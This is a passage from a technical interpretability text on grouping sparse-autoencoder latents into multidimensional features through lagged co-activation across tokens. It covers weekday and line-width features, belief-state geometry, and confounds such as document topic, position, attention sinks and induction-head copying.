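Some texts do name several days in a row. Lubana and colleagues illustrate a point about SAEs with a dialogue in which someone recounts a week, naming the days at intervals of 1 to 13 words. The value changes too, in calendar order, but the gate is still closed most of the time. If weekdays fell at random on one token in eight of such passages, and such passages were rare, the gate's autocorrelation would be about 0.125. Two signed components of the weekday plane would have an energy correlation of about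 0.08 at a lag, compared with 0.33 within a token. Detecting the plane from the lagged statistic would require roughly 16 times as much data, and most weekdays in ordinary text don't occur in such passages.

A model may keep the day active after the word has passed. In the prompts about adding days, Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B copies the day to the final token between layers 15 and 17. But that token comes directly after the name of the day, and the prompt asks for a calculation with the day. Their experiments don't settle whether the weekday plane stays active over longer stretches of ordinary text, though this would be easy to measure.

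Der and colleagues observe the same scattered firing in latents for concepts in general, not just weekdays. A practical version of the procedure would have to use windows of many tokens instead of a single lag, and work with a weaker signal.

### Counts and beliefs change at every token

Other features fit the first two premises very well. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. To do this, the model must track how many characters the current line already contains. This count rises by the length of each token and resets after each line break.

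Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the mean activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Within those six dimensions, the counts lay in order along a twisting curve. Removing the subspace substantially hurt the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing only the activation's position within the subspace changed where the model broke the line. So the model uses a subspace that stays active over long runs of tokens while the value in it constantly changes.

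But the feature's persistence is a problem. Gurnee and colleagues describe the subspace as densely active, so in a corpus of only wrapped text, the gate would never close and there would be no energy correlation. In a mixed corpus, the gate would presumably open for some documents and stay closed for others. That casts doubt on the third premise, because the model represents line width and the number of characters remaining on separate curves, and these matter in the same documents. Lagged energies would probably group both with this feature.

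A smaller example may suit the procedure better. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found five latents in GPT-2 that fire on the characters of a random string in a web address, such as the last part of a link to a social media post. The latents' relative activations depend on how far the character is from the start of the string. The group stays active for up to about ten tokens, its value changes at each token, and few other features should have the same gate.

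#### Belief states

The second family of examples comes from small transformers that researchers trained on artificial sequences. A hidden process with a few states produces the tokens, and anyone who wants to predict the next token has to estimate which state the process is in. If $\eta$ is the vector of probabilities for the states and token $x$ arrives, the new belief is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

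where $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of producing $x$ while moving from one state to another, and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones.

For example, one process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. An observer who has just arrived gives each of the three stages a probability of 1/3. Suppose a 1 appears. It came either from the stage that always gives 1 or, half as likely, from the random stage, so the observer now gives a probability of 2/3 to a random digit coming next and 1/3 to a 0. If another 1 appears, it must have been the random digit, so the observer knows that a 0 is next. The observer's belief changed with both tokens, but it stays within a plane because the three probabilities always add up to 1.

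Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on a different three-state process, whose possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream to a plane reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the original fit was not an artefact of the residual stream's many dimensions.

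A belief of this kind is active at every token, and a later experiment shows what this means for the third premise. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes in parallel and combined their outputs into a single token, out of a vocabulary of 433. The transformer used about 10 dimensions, with a perpendicular subspace for each process, rather than the 242 needed to represent all combinations of states jointly. These subspaces are five genuine multidimensional features that have no gate.

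Temporal grouping might still work here, for a reason the four premises omit. When the processes are independent, only components of the same belief depend on each other over time. The belief's value varies, for example in how far it is from complete uncertainty. This advantage shrinks when the processes influence one another. In a second version of the experiment, each process depended on the outputs of those before it, so the beliefs were correlated, but the transformer still gave them separate subspaces. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports factored beliefs in an even harder case, where agents react to each other. It also gives a reason for caution about using linear maps as evidence, because in one setup they recovered the beliefs with an $R^2$ of at least 0.998 after training but already at least 0.83 before it.

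### When latents take turns

The fourth premise requires stable components, but SAEs may not provide them. Let $m$ be the number of independent directions in which the activation can move from a given point while staying on the surface that contains the data, and let $K$ be the maximum number of latents that can be active at once. Lubana and colleagues prove that if $K\le m$ and the SAE reconstructs the data accurately, then some points in the immediate neighbourhood have different sets of active latents, which they call support switching.

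In the simplest case, a circle with one active latent, each latent covers a single ray from the centre, so even a small step around the circle requires another latent. With two active latents, the condition no longer holds for a circle. But activations can't be negative, so two latents cover only the wedge between their directions, and going all the way round still requires switching. The proposition establishes that switching happens somewhere but not how often, so it's compatible with latents that stay active over most short steps.

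The directions an SAE learns can be arbitrary, as Engels and colleagues found in simulations. They trained small SAEs on points spread evenly around a circle. With two latents, the SAE shifted the origin so that both could be active at every point. With ten latents, the directions spread around the circle, and their positions varied with the random seed. The character count is encoded in the same kind of way. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents for it, each responding to a range of counts, with about two active at a time.

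This violates the fourth premise as stated, but it may strengthen the case for using time. Suppose eight latents divide the circle of plane A in the test signal, with one active at a time, and eight others divide the circle of plane B. Each latent is active on 1.25% of tokens. If two of them were independent, both would be active on about 1.6 of every 10,000 tokens.

| Pair of latents | Both active at one token | Second active one token after the first |
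|---|---|---|
| Same plane | 0 | 14.2 |
| Different planes | 1.6 | 1.6 |

(The numbers are averages per 10,000 tokens.)

A method that links latents when they fire on the same token would not group the eight latents of one circle. But these latents follow each other on the next token nine times as often as chance predicts. This requires the value to change within a run, just as trace learning requires the bar to move. If the value were fixed within each run, the same latent would stay on throughout and no other would follow it.

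Methods that ignore order can still group such latents by their mutual exclusion. In their work on concept manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can code a curved feature. It can span the subspace with a few latents that fire together, divide the curve among latents that exclude each other, or mix the two with many redundant latents. The couplings in their Ising model are positive in the first case, negative in the second and of both signs in the third, so they treat a strong coupling of either sign as a reason to group. In Llama 3.1 8B, their method recovered latents for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a group they had not looked for, about the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But exclusion is a weak signal for rare latents. In the table above, detecting it requires distinguishing 0 coincidences from 1.6, whereas the lagged count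 requires distinguishing 14.2 from 1.6.

Words from one topic also appear at different positions near each other, so lagged co-occurrence counts can't distinguish features that represent parts of a circle from features that represent a topic's vocabulary. Telling them apart again requires the irreducibility test.

### The closest experiment

Luo and colleagues came closest to the first half of the procedure, in an appendix on how latents interact. For each pair of latents $i$ and $j$, they counted how often $j$ fired within 16 tokens of $i$ and divided by the count expected by chance. Averaging this ratio over both directions gives a score $r_{ij}$, which is 1 for unrelated latents. A latent's partners are the eight latents with which it has the highest scores. They found the partners on 2,048 documents and evaluated them on 512 others. As a control, they paired each latent with eight random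 latents that matched its partners in how often they fired and in their learned decay rates.

The groups turned out to be about topics. The paper gives three examples from the Persistent SAE for Pythia-160M, about sports, clinical studies and family. Each consists of a latent and its five strongest partners. Latents in the same group fired near each other far more often than expected by chance, and latents in different groups rarely did. The examples were chosen to cover different topics, so they don't show what a typical group looks like.

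The next experiment, on Gemma-2-2B, covers more latents. Luo and colleagues took a 256-token segment of exam questions on one subject and continued it with a new document, once on the same subject and once on another. For each latent that had been active in the first segment, they compared how active its partners were in the two continuations. The partners were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference was still there up to 256 tokens into the new document. The latent itself showed a smaller difference, and the random latents showed none. So the partners have something in common that persists across a change of document.

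Latents grouped this way seem to share a subject, which is much broader than a multidimensional feature. The score makes this outcome likely. Suppose that a topic takes up 1% of all text. Two latents that fire only in passages on that topic, and independently of each other within those passages, follow one another about 100 times as often as chance predicts, whatever they represent. Latents for "Tuesday" and "meeting" could therefore score equally well as partners for a "Monday" latent.

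Luo and colleagues then tested whether partners help with reconstruction. They extended their correction for a standard SAE, which adds back each latent's activation $a$ from $\tau$ tokens earlier, with links to other latents:

$$\hat x_t^{\,\text{new}}=\hat x_t+W_{\mathrm{dec}}\big(w_\tau\odot a(t-\tau)+M_\tau\,a(t-\tau)\big).$$

The weights $w_\tau$ belong to the original correction. The new matrix $M_\tau$ lets an earlier activation also add back the directions of eight other latents. Four choices of these eight were compared: random latents, the partners, random latents whose directions overlap with the latent's own as much as the partners' do, and the latents with the nearest directions.

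The nearest directions gave the largest improvement, and the partners were only slightly better than random latents with the same overlap. Luo and colleagues had expected a different result. They concluded that the useful information from the past lies mainly along each latent's own direction, which supports their choice of one decay rate per latent. But they add that reconstruction may be a weak signal for judging interactions.

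It is a weak signal for grouping in particular. In the two-plane signal, earlier activations don't predict the next phase. If the SAE's errors are spread evenly around the circle, no weighted sum of those activations can reduce them, so even the correct partners would bring no improvement. The experiment measures whether earlier values predict later ones, but the argument for temporal grouping depends on the gates. The winning choice isn't evidence against multidimensional features either, because when an SAE divides a circle among many latents, the nearest directions are neighbouring parts of the same circle.

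This appendix differs from the procedure in two other ways. The count pools all distances up to 16 tokens, so we can't tell from it how much the lag contributed beyond ordinary co-activation. Luo and colleagues also did not test whether any group was irreducible. Judging from the three examples, most groups would likely fail, since words about sport probably form a mixture, but nobody has computed the indices for them.

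### Slow directions in the residual stream

A method close to linear SFA can also find persistent directions without an SAE. When applied over several lags to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B on 5,000 web documents, it finds directions that stay correlated with themselves for far longer than usual. In a preliminary measurement, 90% of random directions and 90% of principal components lost this correlation within one token, while 90% of the directions chosen for persistence lost it within 17 tokens. Shuffling the tokens within each document reduced that span from 17 tokens to 1. About 31 directions accounted for 80% of the persistence above the random level.

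The 31 directions span a subspace that is slow as a whole. A random direction inside it typically stayed correlated for 25 tokens, compared with 1.5 tokens inside the span of the first 31 principal components. This supports the first premise by showing that persistence exists and is surprisingly concentrated. But most of these directions seem to track properties of a whole web page, such as its register, formatting or boilerplate text, so they stay steady, while the second premise requires them to change. The method also works with signed values, so it would miss both planes of the test signal. And putting everything slow into a single subspace doesn't group the features, just as the predictable code of Temporal Feature Analysis didn't.

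### Grouping without token order

Any temporal method has to be measured against methods that ignore token order. Clarke and colleagues grouped latents by how often they fire on the same token, using Jaccard similarity (the number of tokens where both latents are active divided by the number where at least one is). They removed weak links until the largest cluster had at most 200 latents. In GPT-2, this gave clusters for weekdays and months as well as the one for web addresses. In Gemma-2-2B, one cluster fires on the word "of" in phrases of quantity. One of its latents is active in all these phrases, and the balance between two others shifts gradually from "some of" through "many of" to "almost all of".

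They also found that in larger SAEs, latents fire together less often and the clusters shrink. They take this as a sign that co-occurrence mainly affects small SAEs. But a larger SAE may instead divide the same subspace more finely, so that its latents fire on different tokens rather than together. The lagged count could help decide between these explanations. If latents from a former cluster still follow each other more often than they would in shuffled text, the subspace is probably still there.

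Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, grouped 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B by their decoder directions. The directions in each group lie close to a low-dimensional subspace but need not be similar to each other. Levinson then looked for groups whose activity forms a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart, as beliefs about a few hidden states would, and selected 13.

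The check on these clusters would also be useful for temporal groups. If the latents merely divide up some variable, the best single latent should predict the model's next token as well as the full set of coordinates. In 5 of the 13 clusters, the coordinates did better on at least one of two sets of samples. They did not do better in any of three clusters made of random latents. Steering was less conclusive, since the random clusters scored about as well as most of the real ones. The check concerns what the model does with the coordinates, whereas the indices of Engels and colleagues depend only on how the points are distributed.

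Dalili and Mahdavi train an SAE whose units are subspaces, so features don't have to be grouped afterward. Sparsity applies to whole groups, and a penalty on the rank lets each group use fewer dimensions than it has available. In Mistral 7B, they selected eight groups that responded to the names of months. Two of these contributed 67% of the eight groups' total activity, and one of the two contained all twelve months in a ring. Reconstruction is somewhat worse than with a standard SAE.

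| Study | Evidence for a group | Uses token order | Test of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | Similar decoder directions | No | Irreducibility indices, interventions |
| Clarke and colleagues | Activity on the same token | No | Inspection of examples |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Ising couplings | No | Comparison with known concepts |
| Levinson | Decoder directions in a shared subspace | No | Prediction, steering |
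| Dalili and Mahdavi | Groups learned in training | No | Concept geometry, prediction |
| Luo and colleagues | Activity within 16 tokens | Partly | Persistence of the subject, reconstruction |

None of these studies has run the whole procedure, from lagged energies through clustering to a test of irreducibility, and no other published study seems to have. The transformer with five hidden processes would be a sensible place to start, because its true subspaces are known. Levinson has already recovered all five processes in a model of this type by grouping features by decoder direction, and the average $R^2$ of 0.61 would be a baseline for a temporal method.

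## Confounds in co-variation across token positions

The hardest case for temporal grouping is a topic that switches on two unrelated features together. In the two-plane test signal, this means that both planes share a single gate $g$, which is open on 10% of steps and has an autocorrelation of 0.9, as before:

$$s_1=g\cos\varphi_A,\quad s_2=g\sin\varphi_A,\quad s_3=g\cos\varphi_B,\quad s_4=g\sin\varphi_B.$$

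The two phases are still independent and new at every step, so the right grouping is still {1,2}, {3,4}.

The lagged energies no longer distinguish pairs within a plane from pairs across planes. One step later, every phase has a new value, so an earlier square is related to any later square only through the gate. The correlation is therefore 0.58 for every pair.

At the same step, the covariance between energies is $0.1\times\tfrac14-0.0025=0.0225$ across planes but still only 0.01 within a plane. A method that pairs each component with its most strongly correlated partner would therefore wrongly pair $s_1$ with $s_3$ or $s_4$, in the other plane.

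| Correlation of squares | Same plane | Different planes |
|---|---|---|
| One step apart | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Same step | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Same step, gate open | −1 | 0 |

The last row separates the planes because, while the gate is open, $s_1^2+s_2^2=1$, so each square determines the other, whereas $s_1^2$ and $s_3^2$ are independent. But it does this by removing the gate's variation, which temporal grouping relies on.

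The value of −1 also requires a circle of fixed radius. If the radius $r$ varies independently of the phase, and $m=\mathbb{E}[r^4]/\mathbb{E}[r^2]^2$, the correlation within the plane is $(m-2)/(3m-2)$. It weakens to −0.2 at $m=1.5$ and reaches zero at $m=2$, the value of $m$ for two independent Gaussian coordinates. Mutual information would be a safer measure than correlation here.

In practice nobody observes the gate, and a careless substitute makes the correlations more misleading. Keeping every step at which at least one of the four components is active selects the right steps if the planes share a single gate. With the original independent gates, it gives a correlation of −0.44 between components of different planes and only −0.03 between components of the same plane, because plane B must be open at any of these steps where plane A is closed. Requiring both components of a pair to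 be active avoids this selection effect and gives −1 within planes and 0 across them, whether or not the planes share a gate.

Latents that never fire together can't meet that requirement. Suppose eight latents divide each circle among themselves, with one active at a time. With a shared gate, the average counts per 10,000 tokens are as follows.

| Pair of latents | Both active at one token | Second active one token after the first |
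|---|---|---|
| Same circle | 0 | 14.2 |
| Different circles | 15.6 | 14.2 |

With independent gates, the lagged count was the better guide. Now it is useless, and only mutual exclusion distinguishes the circles.

### Document topic

In real text, the shared gate is often the topic of the document. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured how much of an activation belongs to the text as a whole. They split the activation at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts,

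$$h_{c,t}=\mu+\mathrm{pos}_t+\mathrm{ctx}_c+\mathrm{resid}_{c,t},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average deviation from it at a position, and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average deviation in a text. The text averages formed clusters by document or topic. In GPT-2, their cosine similarity was 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters. For Llama 2 on Wikipedia text the contrast was much weaker, at 0.60 and 0.47.

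Theory also gives a reason to expect latents to follow topics. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) models each document as a mixture of topics, and its embedding as the sum of many small contributions along the directions of those topics. Under the paper's assumptions, the most probable topic strengths are the ones that minimise the usual SAE loss. The strengths are independent of one another given the document's topic proportions, so all co-variation between latents comes from the document. However, the model has one embedding per document rather than one per token, and other models of the data lead to the same loss. The result shows that topics are enough to explain co-variation, but not that they do explain it in a residual stream.

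Subtracting the correlation at a long lag from the one at a short lag reduces the effect of a shared topic. If two unrelated latents each fire at random on a tenth of the tokens in documents on one rare topic, their activities have a correlation of about 0.10 at every lag until the document ends, so most of it cancels. By contrast, the energy correlation within a plane of the original test signal falls from 0.58 at lag one to 0.003 at lag 50, so almost all of it remains. The subtraction doesn't help if the topic comes and goes in short passages, and it would also remove a genuine feature that stays active throughout a document.

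Another control is to subtract each document's average energies, or to compute the correlations within each document. Subtracting the average activation vector instead can fail to remove the confound. If a topic keeps both planes active throughout a document while their phases are spread evenly around the circle, the average vector is close to zero, so subtracting it leaves the energies almost unchanged.

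Subtracting each document's average removes more of a feature's variance the longer the feature lasts. In documents of 256 tokens, it removes about 7% of the variance of a gate with an autocorrelation of 0.9. It removes about half if the autocorrelation is 0.99, which corresponds to open stretches of about 110 tokens for a gate that is open 10% of the time. If a gate stays open for the whole document, the subtraction removes it completely.

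Some latents pose a different problem because what they represent seems to depend on the document. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Some fire on long stretches of text and seem to follow whatever the current subject is. A pair of these latents alternated as one text moved between facts about casinos and the search for a buyer, and as another moved between healthcare and a press conference.

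Steering the model with such pairs shifted its continuations towards the corresponding subject. A language model judge compared the continuations with example texts. For the eleven pairs with the best results, it found 2% to 5% of the continuations unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The researchers can't rule out that these latents represent some very general property. But if their meaning does change, pooling counts over documents mixes relations that hold in one document with relations that hold in another.

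### Position in the text

Two unrelated latents will also co-vary if both depend on how far into the text a token is. Song and Zhong found that GPT-2's position averages $\mathrm{pos}_t$ follow a smooth, often spiral curve in roughly 11 dimensions. Their size relative to the centred activations, averaged over layers, was 0.84 for GPT-2 on web text and 0.14 for Llama 2.

The curve consists almost entirely of slow waves. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies accounted for 99.7% of the structure that Song and Zhong measured. These waves resemble the free responses of SFA, the cosines of elapsed time that an overfitted model produces. But testing on held-out texts doesn't rule out this confound, because every text has a first token, a second token and so on, and the same curve recurs in each. It even recurred when Song and Zhong gave the language model BLOOM random tokens. Random tokens are therefore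 a useful control, since any co-variation that remains can't come from meaning.

Subtracting the average at each position removes this confound. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) uses a similar decomposition to isolate positional information. For grouping, it seems better to subtract position averages from the latents' energies than from the activation vectors, because an SAE trained on complete vectors may respond oddly to vectors without their positional part.

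But position can be a real multidimensional feature. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divided the activation space of GPT-2 Small into subspaces and found some in which similar activations came from similar positions, such as around 117 or 565. Removing position averages before grouping would largely delete such a feature.

Subtracting the average activation at each absolute position would also leave in signals for other kinds of position. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues measured the projection of activations onto each dense latent's direction in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, and correlated it with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. For each distance, they found latents that tracked it. Latents that tracked position in the sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, while those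 that tracked position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. Sentences begin at different places in different texts, so subtracting averages over absolute position doesn't remove a signal for position in the sentence. Controlling for that signal requires comparing tokens at the same distance from the start of their sentences.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

The first token of a text is often an attention sink, a token to which many attention heads direct much of their attention regardless of its meaning. It often also has massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add them, the residual stream carries them through the middle layers, and late blocks cancel them. In Llama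 2 7B, this happens between the 4th and the 62nd of 64 blocks. The affected coordinates always spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

A few such tokens can dominate any statistic based on squares. Suppose two coordinates are independent Gaussians with unit variance, except that one token in 1,000 has the value 100 in both. The correlation between their squares at the same token is then above 0.999. At a lag of one token, it is about −0.001, because the token after an extreme one is ordinary.

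The lag prevents a false group here, but the spikes also hide true groups. A lagged energy correlation of 0.58 among the ordinary tokens would add only about 0.00001 to the overall correlation.

Excluding these tokens is a good control, but it requires identifying them. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, excludes padding and the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text from its training data, but this isn't always enough. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that adding a beginning marker did not move the massive activations in two Llama 2 models, but moved some of them to the marker in Mixtral 8x7B. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), other tokens with little meaning can also have them, and a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward block controls whether they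 appear. Excluding tokens by the size of their activations is therefore safer than excluding them by their identity.

This control is unlikely to remove a useful feature. The activations at these tokens are nearly constant, and coordinates that spike in fixed proportions lie on a line rather than spanning a plane. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that architectural changes could suppress either sinks or massive activations without harming language modelling.

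### Split words and repeated templates

Tokenizers often split a rare name into several pieces. If each piece has its own latent, the latents fire in sequence whenever the name appears. Suppose a three-piece name occurs once in 10,000 tokens and its pieces occur nowhere else. The second latent then follows the first 10,000 times as often as chance predicts. Latents dividing a circle in the original two-plane signal follow each other nine times as often as chance predicts, so ranking by this ratio would put name fragments far ahead of genuine features.

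Direction helps to identify such cases, because the second piece comes only after the first. The grouping procedure loses this information by averaging over both directions. But a strict rule against one-way sequences would also reject the latents for the character count in wrapped text, which fire in order as the line gets longer. Merging each word into a single time step has a similar drawback, because it would erase the position within a random string in a web address, which changes from one piece to the next.

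Licence notices, menus and page footers have the same effect over longer distances. If a notice appears in 1,000 documents, there seem to be 1,000 independent observations that support grouping any two latents it activates, although there is only one. Removing duplicate passages before counting removes most of this effect. But templates with different contents in each copy are harder to detect, and some are informative. A timetable that lists the days in order is one of the few places where the weekday feature is active repeatedly, so a filter for repetitive text could discard the best evidence for that group.

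### Attention copying earlier content forward

Latents can also co-vary because the model has copied information from one token to another. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) isolates the heads that account for 90% of a model's behaviour on a copying task, and finds circuits of induction heads. When a text repeats a phrase, these heads can copy many unrelated features at once. A head often has 64 or 128 dimensions, enough for dozens of planes, so two components being copied together is weak evidence that they share a subspace.

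Lubana and colleagues projected each activation onto the span of the preceding ones and found that a window of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. Part of that figure comes from the size of the window. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would explain about 22% if the variance were spread evenly. The projection also uses the current activation to choose the best weights, so the 80% measures how much the current activation overlaps with earlier ones, not how well they predict it.

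One control is to process two passages separately, as Wang and colleagues did with their chunks. Another is to switch off the attention heads that copy. This is more practical in the sparse-attention models from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, which need substantially fewer heads for the copying task.

Neither control can remove copying and leave every real feature intact. A transformer can use earlier tokens at a later position only through attention. A character count, a belief about a hidden state and a weekday needed for a later calculation all depend on it, so blocking all attention would destroy the persistence that temporal grouping is supposed to find. Blocking only the heads that reproduce repeated phrases makes more sense.

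### Statistics that change along a text

Correlations pooled over positions implicitly assume that the statistics are the same throughout a text. Lubana and colleagues found that they are not, using activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first estimated the number of dimensions in use at each position. Their measure takes activations from many different texts at the same position, scales them to unit length, and computes

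$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}(t)=\frac{1}{\text{average squared cosine between two texts at position }t}.$$

This measure equals $k$ if the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions. It rose steadily along the text, but stayed nearly constant in a surrogate data set, made for comparison by shuffling the activations within each text.

Lubana and colleagues interpret the rise as an increase in the number of concepts, but it could also come from a decrease in the average activation's share of the squared length. The measure includes this average, which all texts share. If a common direction accounts for half of the squared length, $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ can't exceed 4. If its share falls to 30%, the limit rises to 11, even if no new feature has appeared.

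They also measured the cosine similarity between each token and the tokens 5 to 20 positions before it. The pattern of similarities depended on the token's position in the text. For comparison, they built a second surrogate by replacing every similarity at a given lag with the average for that lag, which removes any dependence on position.

Such drift can create co-variation, but the effect is probably small. Suppose that two unrelated latents each fire on 5% of tokens at the start of a text and 15% at the end, with a steady increase in between. Pooling all positions gives a correlation of 0.009, and the latents fire together 1.08 times as often as expected by chance. This correlation is far below the test signal's 0.58, but with a million independent tokens it would be nine standard errors from zero, so it would pass a threshold based on statistical significance alone. Computing the correlations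 within narrow ranges of positions removes most of the drift but leaves less data in each range.

### Sparsity limits and overlapping directions

The SAE can itself create or hide relations between latents. A limit on the number of active latents makes them compete. If 25 latents are equally suited to a token and the SAE keeps 20 of them at random, the activities of any two correlate at −0.04, even if they represent unrelated features. The effect is much stronger for latents on the same curve, because one can often replace another.

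Bhalla and colleagues examined this in their work on concept manifolds, using synthetic data built from 48 known shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Compact groups were most common when the SAE allowed about four active latents. With fewer, the SAE broke the shapes up, and with many more, it spread each shape over redundant latents. The relations between a shape's latents can therefore be positive or negative depending on the SAE's sparsity limit, so it would be sensible to repeat any grouping with several limits.

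Their Ising model doesn't solve the problem of a shared gate, because it only uses whether each latent is active. In the signal at the start of this section, all four components are active at exactly the same steps. If eight latents divide each circle instead, the model needs negative couplings within a circle and positive couplings between circles. A method that groups latents by strong couplings of either sign would merge the two circles. Using only the negative couplings would separate them, but would fail for latents that span a plane and fire together.

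Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that dense latents tend to form pairs with nearly opposite directions, in which each latent covers one half of a line. The two never need to be active together, though they may often follow each other. A lagged count would correctly group them, but the group would be a one-dimensional feature.

Discarding all dense latents because they co-occur with almost everything could throw away real features. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the subspace of these latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, almost no dense latents appeared. Removing an equally large set of other latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the residual stream.

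Overlapping decoder directions cause another problem when one measures projections instead of SAE activations. In the original test signal, $s_1$ and $s_3$ have independent gates. Suppose the network writes them, scaled to equal variance, along directions with a cosine similarity of 0.3. Projecting the activations onto those directions mixes the two signals, so the squared projections have a correlation of 0.20 at the same step and 0.10 one step later.

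An SAE's encoder can suppress some of this interference. To test for the rest, one can compare candidate groups with other latents whose directions overlap just as much, as Luo and colleagues did in their reconstruction test. This comparison is informative, but a strict version would penalise a real circle, because a circle's geometry makes neighbouring latents overlap.

### Comparing the controls

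No single control deals with all of these confounds, and most can remove a real feature as well.

| Control | Rules out | Leaves | Real features at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from different documents | Document topic | Split words, grammar, overlapping directions | Those that last beyond a sentence |
| Random order within each text | Relations that don't depend on order | Shared gates that open in runs | Those active throughout a text |
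| Random latents matched for frequency and persistence | Effects of firing rate and timescale | Topic, copying, shared gates | Few |
| Subtracting position means | Absolute position | Position within a sentence | Position itself |
| Subtracting document means of energies | Topics that last for a whole text | Topics that last for a passage | Those active throughout a text |
| Requiring both components to be active | A shared gate | Overlapping directions | Those whose latents take turns |
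| Interventions | Structure that the model doesn't use | Separate features that the model combines | Those with backup copies elsewhere |

Grouping features by the difference between real documents and the shuffled documents of Luo and colleagues would select the topic effects that one wants to exclude. A researcher should instead keep the feature pairs that still co-vary in the shuffled text, and then check whether split words or fixed phrases cause the co-variation.

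The two surrogates of Lubana and colleagues also have different uses. Shuffling each text preserves its topic, so the lagged correlations that remain estimate the topic's contribution, which one can subtract. Replacing similarities with their average at each lag would not help, because the grouping statistic already averages over positions and so would not change.

Shuffling tokens also makes chance correlations look smaller than they are. Neighbouring tokens in real text aren't independent observations, because gates stay open for a while. For two components from different planes of the original test signal, the correlation of energies in a finite sample varies about 2.1 times as much as it would after shuffling. A test against shuffled text would therefore find too many groups. Shifting one latent's activation sequence relative to the other's, and wrapping the end around to the beginning,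 gives a fairer comparison because it preserves the persistence of both.

In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a latent's partners could still differ in topic from the matched random latents, so the comparison does not rule out topic as a confound. A stricter comparison would use latents that activate in the same documents as the candidate group, and equally often. If the candidates still followed one another more closely than these latents did, document topic could not explain the difference.

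Interventions can test whether the model uses the group, which correlations cannot. Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations from the average for one value of a concept to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the corresponding outputs changed smoothly. If planes A and B share a gate, one could move the point in plane A while keeping the point in plane B fixed, which never happens without intervention if the two phases always change together.

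It is less clear how an intervention would show that two components belong to one feature. One could test whether the effect of changing one component depends on the value of the other, but separate features can pass this test too. In the prompt "Two days from Monday is", for example, the effect of changing the day depends on the number. The test can also miss a real plane. If a later layer reads a weighted sum of the two coordinates, changing one has the same effect on that sum whatever the value of the other.
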